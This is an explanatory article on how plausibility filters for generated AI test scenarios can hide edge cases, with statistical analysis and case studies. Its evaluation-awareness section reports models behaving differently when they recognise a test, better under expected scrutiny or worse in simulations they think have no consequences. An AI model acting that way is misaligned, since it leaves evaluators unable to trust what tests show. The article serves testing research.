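# Does filtering generated test scenarios for plausibility hide important edge cases?

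## Generated test scenarios and the filters that screen them

A generated test scenario is a situation that a program creates to test an AI system, rather than one that engineers record from real use or write by hand. Developers of chatbots, image classifiers and driving software generate hundreds or thousands of these scenarios, and some make no sense. Many test pipelines therefore include a plausibility filter, which is any step that rejects, rewrites or down-weights generated scenarios because they seem unlikely, unrealistic or impossible. The filter can also remove edge cases, which are much of what testers are looking for. An edge case is a rare but possible situation near or beyond the limits of what the designers had in mind.

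### From a written policy to a reported failure

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests for a language-model agent that handles complaints on a food-delivery platform in seven markets. The tests start from the company's standard operating procedure, the written rules on refunds, compensation and handing a customer over to a human. A program called the scenario compiler lists the decision branches in these rules, the points where some fact changes what the agent should do, and builds a test case for each branch.

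One branch concerns a customer whose food has not arrived. When the agent looks up the order, it may find that the courier is still on the way, or that the order is marked as delivered although the customer denies receiving anything. The rules can call for different handling in each situation. For the disputed delivery, the compiler sets up an order with the status "delivered", gives a simulated customer a goal and some initial knowledge, and sets the conditions for a pass. If any part of a case is missing, the compiler drops the case rather than fill the gap with a default. This is a mild filter because it checks whether a case is complete, not whether it is likely.

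When the case runs, the simulated customer, played by another language model, opens by complaining that the order has not arrived. The agent can query the order, reply or take an action such as a refund. A separate program holds the order records and changes them only when someone carries out an action or a scheduled event falls due. The simulated customer does not know that the order is recorded as delivered until the agent mentions it or a card on the screen shows it, and only then insists that nothing came. Afterwards, an assessment step compares the transcript and the final records with the pass conditions, which neither participant has seen. To pass, the agent must have taken the required steps, such as looking up the order before making a claim about it, done nothing that the rules forbid and left the records in the right state.

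The latest version of the platform's model passed 94.1 per cent of 559 cases and failed 33. Jiang and colleagues interpret such a figure narrowly, as holding for these cases under this version of the rules. It does not include cases that were never run.

Tests of automated driving go through much the same stages. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2025) lists them as source material, generation, a scenario database, selection, execution and assessment. Filtering happens during selection, where some researchers now use language models to judge how closely a generated drive matches real conditions, so that only realistic drives go on to the simulator.

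### Five properties behind the word "plausible"

A reviewer who calls a scenario implausible may have any of five objections, and one can apply to a scenario when another does not.

| Property | A scenario has it when | Example that has it | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | a right response exists within the system's task | a digitally altered dog, still recognisable, shown to an animal classifier | realistic |
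| Feasible | physics and the rules of the setting allow it | a school bus lying upside down on the road | likely |
| Likely | it comes up often in use | a customer asks when an on-time order will arrive, in a test of disputed deliveries | relevant |
| Realistic | it is hard to tell apart from a record of actual use | a fluent chat in which the customer quotes, to the cent, a refund that the platform has not yet calculated | feasible |
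| Relevant | it exercises the behaviour under test | a disputed delivery for which the company has no rule and no agreed answer | valid |

The altered dog comes from Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They call an input to an image classifier valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. Conventional software often checks for inputs outside its domain. For example, a square-root function can raise an exception when it receives a negative number. An animal classifier has no such check, so it labels a photograph of a car as an animal. The photograph is useless for testing animal recognition even though it is realistic.

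A test scenario can be valid even if the system cannot do what the user wants. In the customer-support tests in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent can pass by correctly telling the customer that a request is out of scope. A filter that discards every request with no path to a solution would discard valid tests.

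In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) randomly rotated and moved 3D models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, then showed the resulting pictures to Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier of the time. For the median object, the classifier got 3.09 per cent of the poses right. That figure alone is weak evidence about failures on the road, because random rotation produces many poses that no vehicle is likely to take. Real photographs provide stronger evidence. The team found pictures on the internet of objects in unusual poses, including an overturned bus, and the classifier got those wrong too. Later networks improved but were still less accurate on unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, measured an average accuracy drop of 29.5 per cent across 38 networks, and 14.5 per cent for the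 best of them. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited viewing time still did better than the networks.

The bus is both an edge case and out-of-distribution, which means it is unlike the data used to train a model (or, when the term describes a filter, unlike the data the filter is based on). An adversarial input is one that an attacker or a search program chose because it makes the system fail. "Edge case" describes a situation in the world, "out-of-distribution" compares an input with a particular data set, and "adversarial" describes how the input was chosen. A search program that rotates a bus until the classifier fails can produce an input that fits all three terms.

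Adversarial inputs vary in how realistic they are. Riccio and Tonella point out that a working camera would hardly ever record the pixel-level corruptions that some generators add to images, and they consider such inputs more useful for security testing than for functional testing. The adversarial calls in *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a set of 100 scenarios for voice agents, include a caller who has lost an active bank card and presses the agent to send a replacement without the required step of freezing the lost card first. Such calls are presumably rare, but they are realistic.

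Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, asked five people to rate each of 100 scenarios from a benchmark of AI behaviour under pressure, scoring several of these properties separately. On a five-point scale, the scenarios averaged 4.23 for relevance (how important it is that an AI handles them well) and 3.86 for plausibility (how likely they are in real use), the lowest of the five average ratings. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility score to deliberate attacks, which they consider essential to the benchmark. Their headline figure for "overall realism", 4.10, is the mean of all five ratings, including relevance and clarity, so using it as a cut-off would mix the properties again.

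### Where a filter can sit

The simplest method is to generate scenarios first and reject some afterwards. Laskar and colleagues at the company Dialpad began with about 350,000 real support transcripts and grouped them into 858 recurring workflows. A language-model judge repaired or removed weak workflow descriptions until 130 remained, and human experts cut those to 80. A language model then generated 1,800 candidate scenarios from the 80 workflows. GPT-5.5 played the support agent in each scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the team kept the top 500 scenarios among those that GPT-5.5 could complete.

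In this last cut, a good scenario can score badly because GPT-5.5 handled it badly. Under the rating prompt, a conversation counts as low quality if the agent omits tool calls or discloses private data prematurely, among other faults. The surviving scenarios were still difficult. The best of the 17 models the team later tested passed 45 per cent of them on average across five judges.

*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) filters scenarios by difficulty, which has a similar side effect. It keeps a scenario only if at least one leading model scores 70 per cent or less and at least one other scores 100. This removes tests that are too easy and tests that may be impossible to pass, but it also removes sound scenarios that every current model fails.

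Other pipelines send a failing scenario back for another attempt. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model compares each new scenario description with the existing ones, and the generator gets feedback and tries again if the description is too similar. The pipeline in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) checks structure with scripts and meaning with a language model, and regenerates the faulty component until it passes. Rewriting saves scenarios that have one repairable fault, but it can also remove the unusual detail that made a scenario worth running. Nobody can later count these losses unless the developer stores the drafts.

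A filter can also act before any scenario exists, as a limit on where the generator searches. Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, build tests for airline and retail service agents by combining company policies. A language model first scores every pair of policies from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. The generator picks a starting policy at random, with equal chances for all, and then moves from policy to policy. If E(g,h) is the score for policies g and h, the chance of moving from g to h is

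P(h | g) = E(g,h) / Σₖ E(g,k),

where the sum runs over all the policies that the generator could move to from g. At any given step, then, a pairing with a score of 1 comes up a tenth as often as a pairing with a score of 10. Suppose a policy has ten neighbours, nine with the top score and one with the bottom score. The unlikely neighbour gets 1 chance in 91, where a uniform draw would give it 1 in 10. The generator does not forbid the odd combination, but a small test set will probably not contain it. Levi and Kadar want the combinations to match real-world distributions, but the scores are a language model's estimates and not counts from conversation logs.

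Finally, people can do the filtering. At least two annotators examine each scenario in *GuardianAgentBench*, and it is kept only if both approve. They reject scenarios for problems such as ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and unrealistic tool simulations. Petrova and Burden also had people review every machine-generated scenario, including those from Petri, an auditing tool that generates adversarial conversations automatically. Human reviewers can explain why they rejected a scenario, but "unrealistic" in their notes may still refer to any of the five properties.

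### Why developers filter at all

Some generated tests have no right answer. An animal classifier's output for a photograph of a car doesn't show how well it recognises animals, so an error rate that includes such pictures is an inaccurate measure of the system's quality.

False alarms also waste engineers' time. Jiang and colleagues note that a failure in customer service may come from the model, the written rules, a tool, the simulator, the judge or the surrounding software, and the developer must find out which before fixing anything. If a simulated order system returns impossible data, an engineer can end up looking for a bug that does not exist.

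The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The study asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. These scores measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

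Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour much is less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested also changed its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. It also cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. Filtering for realism to keep models from recognising tests is a reasonable precaution, but the case for it is weaker than the case for removing tests without a right answer. It also assumes that models recognise tests by their implausibility.

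### When a filter hides an edge case

A filter hides an edge case when it removes a scenario that could occur in use and in which the system fails even though a better response was available.

Suppose the delivery platform added a language model to its pipeline to reject contradictory stories, and the model rejected the disputed delivery because the order record and the customer disagree. That would be a mistake, since non-receipt is one of the platform's typical complaints. The effect of the mistake depends on how the agent would have responded. If it would have looked up the order and handled the dispute by the rules, the developers lose a test that the agent would have passed. If it would have insisted that the order was delivered without checking, they miss a genuine failure and may first discover it in a conversation with a real customer. Rejecting the scenario in which a customer knows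 the exact amount of a refund that hasn't been calculated hides no edge case, even if the agent would have handled it badly.

To find out which of these has happened, someone has to run the system on the rejected scenarios. Laskar and colleagues tested 17 models on the 500 scenarios they kept, so we can't tell from their results how the same models would have done on the other 1,300. How much the filtering lost depends on what share of the genuine failures were in the rejected group.

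## How a filter changes which failures are found

Suppose that a generator produces a candidate scenario x with probability g(x), and that the filter accepts it with probability a(x). Under a strict rule a(x) is always 0 or 1, while a filter that only down-weights odd scenarios has values in between. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x although a better response was available, and let R(x) be 1 if x could occur in use. Otherwise each is 0. The hidden share, which is the fraction of genuine failures that the filter removes, is then

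H = Σ g(x) [1 − a(x)] F(x) R(x) / Σ g(x) F(x) R(x),

where both sums run over all the candidates. A situation that the generator never produces appears in neither sum, so even a hidden share of zero doesn't mean that the tests cover everything that could happen.

### The shift in the observed failure rate

The filter also changes the failure rate that testers see. Without a filter they would expect E[F], the average of F over everything the generator produces. With one they would expect E[aF]/E[a], the average over accepted scenarios only. The difference is

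E[aF]/E[a] − E[F] = (E[aF] − E[a]E[F]) / E[a] = Cov(a,F) / E[a].

The covariance Cov(a,F) is positive if the filter accepts failing scenarios more readily than passing ones, and negative if it accepts them less readily. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same expression for surveys that some people don't answer. The expression follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the filter works.

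Filtering leaves the failure rate unchanged when the filter accepts failing and passing scenarios at the same average rate. A filter that discarded a random fifth of the candidates would meet this condition but still hide about a fifth of the genuine failures. An accurate failure rate is therefore not evidence that the filter hides only a small share of genuine failures.

Filters that prefer likely text will probably bias the observed failure rate. In one task from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to swap each article in a jumbled sentence with the word before it. Both were more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable sentence. These are old models and the task is artificial, but a filter that kept only the probable sentences would have made the models look more accurate than they were. Difficulty filters, such as the one in *Implicit Intelligence*, raise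 the observed failure rate instead.

Pipelines that retry a failed record instead of discarding it also have an acceptance probability. *CasualSynth* (2026) describes a generator in which a program fixes the facts of a record, a language model writes the text, and a checker rejects any text that contradicts the facts. If attempt k succeeds with probability pₖ after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of acceptance within K attempts is 1 − Π(1 − pₖ). Suppose that on each attempt the model gets an ordinary set of facts right 90 per cent of the time and a strange set 10 per cent of the time. With one attempt, the ordinary set is nine times as likely to survive. With five attempts, it is about 2.4 times as likely, because the strange set gets through 41 per cent of the time. Retries therefore reduce the bias against strange cases but don't eliminate it.

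### A worked example with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a filter keeps 800 of 1,000 candidate scenarios. The system fails on 16 of the 800, and all 16 could occur. It would also fail on 60 of the 200 removed scenarios, of which 45 could never occur and 15 could.

| Group | Scenarios | Failures | Failures that could never occur | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Removed | 200 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
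| All | 1,000 | 76 | 45 | 31 |

The filter hides 15 of 31 genuine failures (48 per cent), but without it, 45 of the 76 reported failures (59 per cent) would be false.

The observed failure rate is 2 per cent with the filter and 7.6 per cent without it. The formula gives the same gap of 5.6 percentage points, since the covariance is 0.016 − 0.8 × 0.076 = −0.0448, and dividing by 0.8 gives −0.056. Neither rate is correct for the scenarios that could occur. Of the removed scenarios, 15 are certainly possible and 45 are certainly impossible, so if all 800 kept scenarios are possible, the total number of possible scenarios is between 815 and 955. The failure rate among them is then between 3.2 and 3.8 per cent.

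Running a million candidates through the same filter would give a very precise estimate of 2 per cent, but it would still be too low. Meng found the same problem in polling for the 2016 US election. A correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it made an estimate from 2.3 million answers no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of 400.

An engineer who reviewed the 60 failures in the removed group would find 15 genuine ones, or one in every four reports. The review would be well worth the time if those 15 included a refund to the wrong customer, but a poor use of time if they were all clumsy phrasings.

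### What the tests are for

The importance of the 15 hidden failures also depends on why the developer is testing. The aim may be to estimate the failure rate in use, to find distinct kinds of failure, or to show that no severe failure exists, and each aim requires a different filter.

To estimate a failure rate, testers need scenarios in roughly the proportions found in real use. Removing impossible scenarios helps, and removing rare ones does little harm. If the filter wrongly removes situations that make up 0.1 per cent of use, the estimate can be off by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The larger danger is a generator whose proportions are wrong from the start. *CART* (2026), a program that adapts its attacks on a language model based on what has worked so far, runs more tests on some categories of failure than on others. According to its documentation, these shares do not estimate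 how common the failures are in the real world.

To find distinct kinds of failure, a developer needs only one clear example of each, so how often an example comes up hardly matters. A good filter for this purpose removes duplicates and scenarios without a right answer, but doesn't remove scenarios for being unlikely. Hiding the 15 failures does no harm if they have the same causes as the 16 visible ones, but if they share a cause that appears nowhere else, the developer misses a whole kind of failure. Counting failures doesn't show which is the case, which is a reason to group them by cause, as *ProbeAgent* (2026) does for agents that write code and use websites. Search programs can also miss kinds of failure. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods that look for individual failures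 tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe.

Showing that no severe failure exists is much harder, and a plausibility filter can do the most damage here. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that when testers can only observe a system's inputs and outputs, proving the absence of failures may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of tests. Testers can instead estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 independent tests without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 3,000 tests without a failure are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But the limit applies only to the kind of scenario that the filter lets through. If the filter wrongly removes 1 per cent of what happens in use, the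 system could fail in all of that 1 per cent, and no number of tests on the rest would reveal it.

### Why long scenarios look unlikely

A filter that scores a whole scenario by its likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A support conversation with twenty steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given what came before, has a joint probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A three-step conversation with two steps at 0.9 and one odd step at 0.15 also comes to about 12 per cent. A threshold of 20 per cent rejects both, although nothing odd happens in the long one.

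One fix is to use the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which is 0.9 for the long conversation and about 0.5 for the short one. But if one of the twenty steps had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the mean would drop only to 0.64, and the filter might accept a conversation with a nearly impossible step. A separate check on the least likely step would catch this.

The problem is worse if the filter scores exact wording. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. Most sensible sentences are therefore extremely improbable as exact strings. To find how often a kind of situation comes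 up in any wording, a tester has to add the probabilities of a great many texts.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Likelihood can also guide a search without serving as a cut-off. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from the observation that testers can nearly always find some failure if they allow any surroundings at all. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid the crash. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure:

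maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the last state is a failure.

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of a disturbance xₜ, such as a pilot's turn, in the situation sₜ. A learning program chooses the disturbances and receives the logarithm of each one's likelihood as a reward, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. At the end, it gets a bonus if a failure occurred, or a penalty that grows with how far the test was from a failure.

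Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The search steers towards failure and starts from encounters that are likely to end in one, so the 18 per cent does not measure risk. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017 per cent.

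One of the near-collisions had a joint probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density depends on the model's units for speeds and turns, so a fixed cut-off would mean very little. Lee and colleagues use these densities only to compare encounters.

Their tests with three aircraft make a stronger case against filtering for realism. The simulator placed the aircraft at equal distances on a circle, all heading for the centre, which is not a typical traffic pattern. In some of these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the system coordinated aircraft in pairs, which was a real design fault. The ACAS X team already knew about the fault and was working on it, so the search only confirmed it. Still, a reviewer who rejected the circle as unrealistic would have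 removed a test that exposed the fault.

Other results support considering how likely a scenario is. Some near-collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. The designers could make ACAS X intervene sooner, but pilots would then get more alerts in harmless encounters, so a developer can have good reasons to leave a known failure unfixed.

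Rewarding likelihood can also lead the learning program to choose only likely disturbances and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They tested a search method with stronger exploration on a simulated car and a pedestrian crossing the road. It found failures in scenarios that other learning methods could not solve, without using a measure of how close the car had come to the pedestrian.

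### Rare in a test set, common in use

A failure that occurs in one in a million conversations occurs about 100 times a day in a service with 100 million conversations a day. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), so a fault in one in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), so a fault that affected one user in a million would reach about a thousand people. These figures don't account for attackers, who can make a rare input common by deliberately using it.

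A test set of 1,000 conversations has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if failures are improbable enough, an estimate from plain sampling will almost certainly be zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too small to estimate by plain sampling, because it would take too much computation.

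Developers can try to extrapolate instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model produces an unwanted behaviour in response to each test query, even if it doesn't do so on a single attempt. After rescaling these probabilities, they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

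The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which a plausibility filter can make false. If the filter removes odd queries, and those are the most likely to trigger the behaviour, the ten highest scores will be too low and so will the forecast.

### Weighting scenarios instead of removing them

Importance sampling lets testers run many unusual scenarios without giving them too much influence on the estimated failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) its probability in the tests. From N tests, the estimate is

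P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] F(xᵢ).

A scenario that is ten times as common in the tests as in use has a weight of one tenth. If a scenario can never occur in use, its probability p(x) is 0, so its failures have a weight of zero.

Suppose that one support conversation in 1,000 concerns a customer with two open orders who disputes only one of them. The agent fails in half of these conversations and in 1 per cent of all others, so its true failure rate is about 1.05 per cent. A plain sample of 1,000 conversations would contain one two-order case on average. The testers instead run 500 two-order cases and 500 others, and they see about 250 failures in the first group and 5 in the second. They weight each result by its group's real share of conversations divided by its share of the test, which gives 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for two-order cases and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for the others. The estimated failure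 rate is then (250 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998) / 1,000, or about 1.05 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent without weighting. The testers get a fair overall figure and also learn that the agent handles two-order disputes badly.

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) concentrates tests on inputs that are more likely to produce a given output, then corrects for this with weights. Yang and colleagues change the model's parameters so that a rare output becomes more common, sample from the changed model and weight the results. For a family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Their method covers only part of what a scenario test is for, because it measures how often a model produces a rare response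 to a fixed prompt, not how often users present the model with a rare situation.

Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give an estimate with infinite variance. This happens when the tests rarely include a scenario that is fairly common in use, because a single failure there then gets a very large weight. The problem is worse for long texts because the ratios for each token multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of nearly 14,000. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends mixing some ordinary cases into the tests. If a tenth of the tests come from the distribution in use, no weight can exceed 10.

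Liu and colleagues have the original, unchanged model write many responses in parallel. They pause it at intervals and group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, which share the group's total probability. A group with 1 per cent of the probability may get as many continuations as a group with 50 per cent, but each of the first group's continuations counts for a fiftieth as much. The estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

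For scenario tests, the main difficulty is determining the probability p(x). A delivery platform can count disputed deliveries in its logs, but it can't count situations that haven't happened yet. If a language model guesses the probabilities, as in *IntellAgent*, its errors carry over into the resulting estimate. Even so, a wrong weight on a recorded failure is easier to correct than a deletion, because developers can change the weight without rerunning the test.

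### Where the filter accepts nothing

Weights can also undo the effect of a filter, as long as it accepts every possible scenario some of the time. If a(x) is 0.05, one scenario in twenty of that kind survives, and each survivor can stand for twenty. If a(x) is zero there are no survivors to weight. For an estimate from the kept scenarios, the expected value is

E[P̂] = P − Σ p(x) F(x), with the sum over all x for which a(x) = 0,

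where P is the true failure rate in use. The missing part is exactly the failure probability in the region that the filter closes off. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the 800 kept scenarios would look the same if the system failed on all 200 removed ones or on none of them.

Corso and colleagues therefore require q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure could occur. The same problem arises when researchers use records of an old decision rule to predict how a new one would perform. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that these predictions can be badly wrong if the old rule never took some of the actions the new one would take. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the size of the error as the expected reward from those actions, which matches the missing sum above.

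*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) describes the usual precaution in that field, which is to keep every probability above a small minimum. Developers can do the same in a test pipeline by running a few randomly chosen rejects, which also lets them estimate the share of failures the filter hides. Running 5 per cent of the rejects would add about 10 tests to the 800.

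## Filters that measure distance from known data

How a filter judges plausibility determines which scenarios it never accepts. Many filters for image tests measure how far a generated image is from the classifier's training images and reject it if the distance is too large. Researchers have compared some of these filters' decisions with human judgements of the same images, which makes it possible to count the images the filters wrongly remove.

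### How reconstruction error becomes a filter

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input. Its first half compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its second half redraws the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to learn what its training images have in common, such as the pen strokes of handwritten digits. It copies images like those in its training set well but usually copies unfamiliar ones badly.

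To build a filter, a developer first trains an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. The developer then runs each generated image through it, measures the difference between the image and the copy, and rejects the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use the average squared difference per pixel:

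d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²,

where x is the image, x′ is the copy, W and H are the width and height in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels. The sum runs over all pixels and channels.

This measure ignores what the pixels mean. Suppose a grey-scale image of a digit is 28 by 28 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. If 600 background pixels have a brightness of 0.2, as on a poor scan, an autoencoder trained only on black backgrounds may reproduce them as black. The error is then 600 × 0.04 / 784, or about 0.031. If the background is black but the digit has a stray stroke of 20 pure white pixels, which the autoencoder leaves out, the error is 20 / 784, or about 0.026. The grey background gets a worse score than the stroke, even though people could still easily read the digit on the grey background and the stroke might make it illegible.

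### Two ways to set the threshold

SelfOracle, Stocco and colleagues' tool, needs only normal images. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors on the training set. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool sets the threshold so that this fraction of the area under the curve lies above it. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the filter should reject about one normal image in 10,000. The rate applies only to images like those in the training set, so the filter may be far more likely to reject an unusual but valid image.

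DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) also needs a set of images that are clearly invalid. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced it in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021). Their version uses a variational autoencoder, which describes each image by a probability distribution and can therefore estimate how probable the original pixels are. For a classifier of handwritten digits, their invalid images are small grey pictures of clothing. They try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if the filter keeps most digits and rejects most clothes.

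The best F-measure was 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.94 for house numbers, where the invalid images were photographs of animals and vehicles. But digits are easy to distinguish from pictures of trousers, and doing so doesn't show that a filter can distinguish an unusual digit from an unrecognizable one. Neither method uses generated images to set its threshold.

Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle to run inside a car, not to screen tests. In 72 simulated drives, they introduced night, rain and snow, which were missing from the training data. The tool predicted 77 per cent of the crashes and off-road episodes up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions. High reconstruction error was therefore a sign that the driving network was about to fail. A test filter based on the same score would tend to remove the scenarios in which the car fails, including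 ordinary ones such as driving in heavy rain at night.

Dola and colleagues suggest also placing the filter in front of the deployed network, so that the system returns an error instead of a prediction when an image is too unfamiliar. If the deployed system rejects exactly the images that the filter rejects in testing, the filter hides no wrong answers. Developers then have to test the filter too, because every false rejection becomes a needless error in use.

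### How the filters compared with people

In 2022, Riccio and Tonella tested both filters against human judgement. They ran five generators on three tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from photographs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers that a generative model turns into an image. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, changes its control points and converts the drawing back.

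Each generator produced 100 images for each of the two digit tasks, and all except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. The classifier's answer differed from the expected one for every image. Two assessors from a paid pool of 220 looked at each image and either named its class or marked it as outside the task. The classifiers, such as LeNet and VGG16, were already old, so the results are evidence about filters and not about current image recognition.

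On average, the filters agreed with the assessors 78 per cent of the time. That average gives each task equal weight, although ImageNet contributed few images. It also combines very different kinds of mistake. The following table adds up the counts for the individual generators.

| Task | Valid images rejected by DAIV | Valid images rejected by SelfOracle | Invalid images accepted by DAIV | Invalid images accepted by SelfOracle |
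|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 138 of 459 | 60 of 459 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| House numbers | 78 of 296 | 47 of 296 | 30 of 70 | 41 of 70 |
| ImageNet | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 216 of 819 | 107 of 819 | 55 of 95 | 66 of 95 |

The assessors agreed on 914 images and found 819 of them valid. A filter that accepted everything would have matched them 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for DAIV and 81 per cent for SelfOracle. Most of the images the filters rejected were valid (216 of 256 for DAIV and 107 of 136 for SelfOracle). The filters would compare better on a generator that produced more invalid images, but on these five generators they made the test sets worse by the assessors' standard.

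The worst results came from the digits that DeepXplore altered. DAIV rejected 65 images that people found valid and accepted all 18 that they found invalid. The false rejections were mostly due to the background. Every training image has a pure black background, but DeepXplore can brighten the whole picture or add patches of random pixels. People can still read the digit, but the autoencoder copies the image poorly. Some of the invalid images were almost entirely black or white. An almost black image is presumably easy to copy, since every training image is mostly black.

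DLFuzz adds fainter noise. Of the 99 digits it generated that people found valid, DAIV rejected 59 and SelfOracle rejected none. The two filters used very similar networks trained on the same digit dataset, so the choice of threshold made a large difference.

On house numbers, DAIV and SelfOracle both rejected all 46 valid images from DeepJanus, and the only DeepJanus image SelfOracle accepted was one that people found invalid. DeepJanus draws in black and white, whereas the training images are colour photographs, so its drawings are far from the training data even though people can often read them.

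On ImageNet, the filters rejected nothing. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns edges, textures and patches of colour that it can combine into almost any picture, so both filters accepted images from Sinvad that had these features but showed no recognisable object. DAIV had the added problem that its invalid images were photographs of celebrities, which share many low-level features with ImageNet photographs. The reconstruction scores for the two sets overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well.

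Riccio and Tonella also applied a filter of their own by discarding every image on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. That removed 166 of the 1,080 images, including 134 of the 500 house numbers and half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures. Some of these disagreements may come from careless answers, although every assessor had to pass an attention check. Others probably concern images at the limit of what people can recognise, where edge cases are likely. The agreement figures therefore describe the easier images. (Disagreement between judges is a wider problem, which also affects tests of driving systems and chatbots.)

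### When the right answer changes

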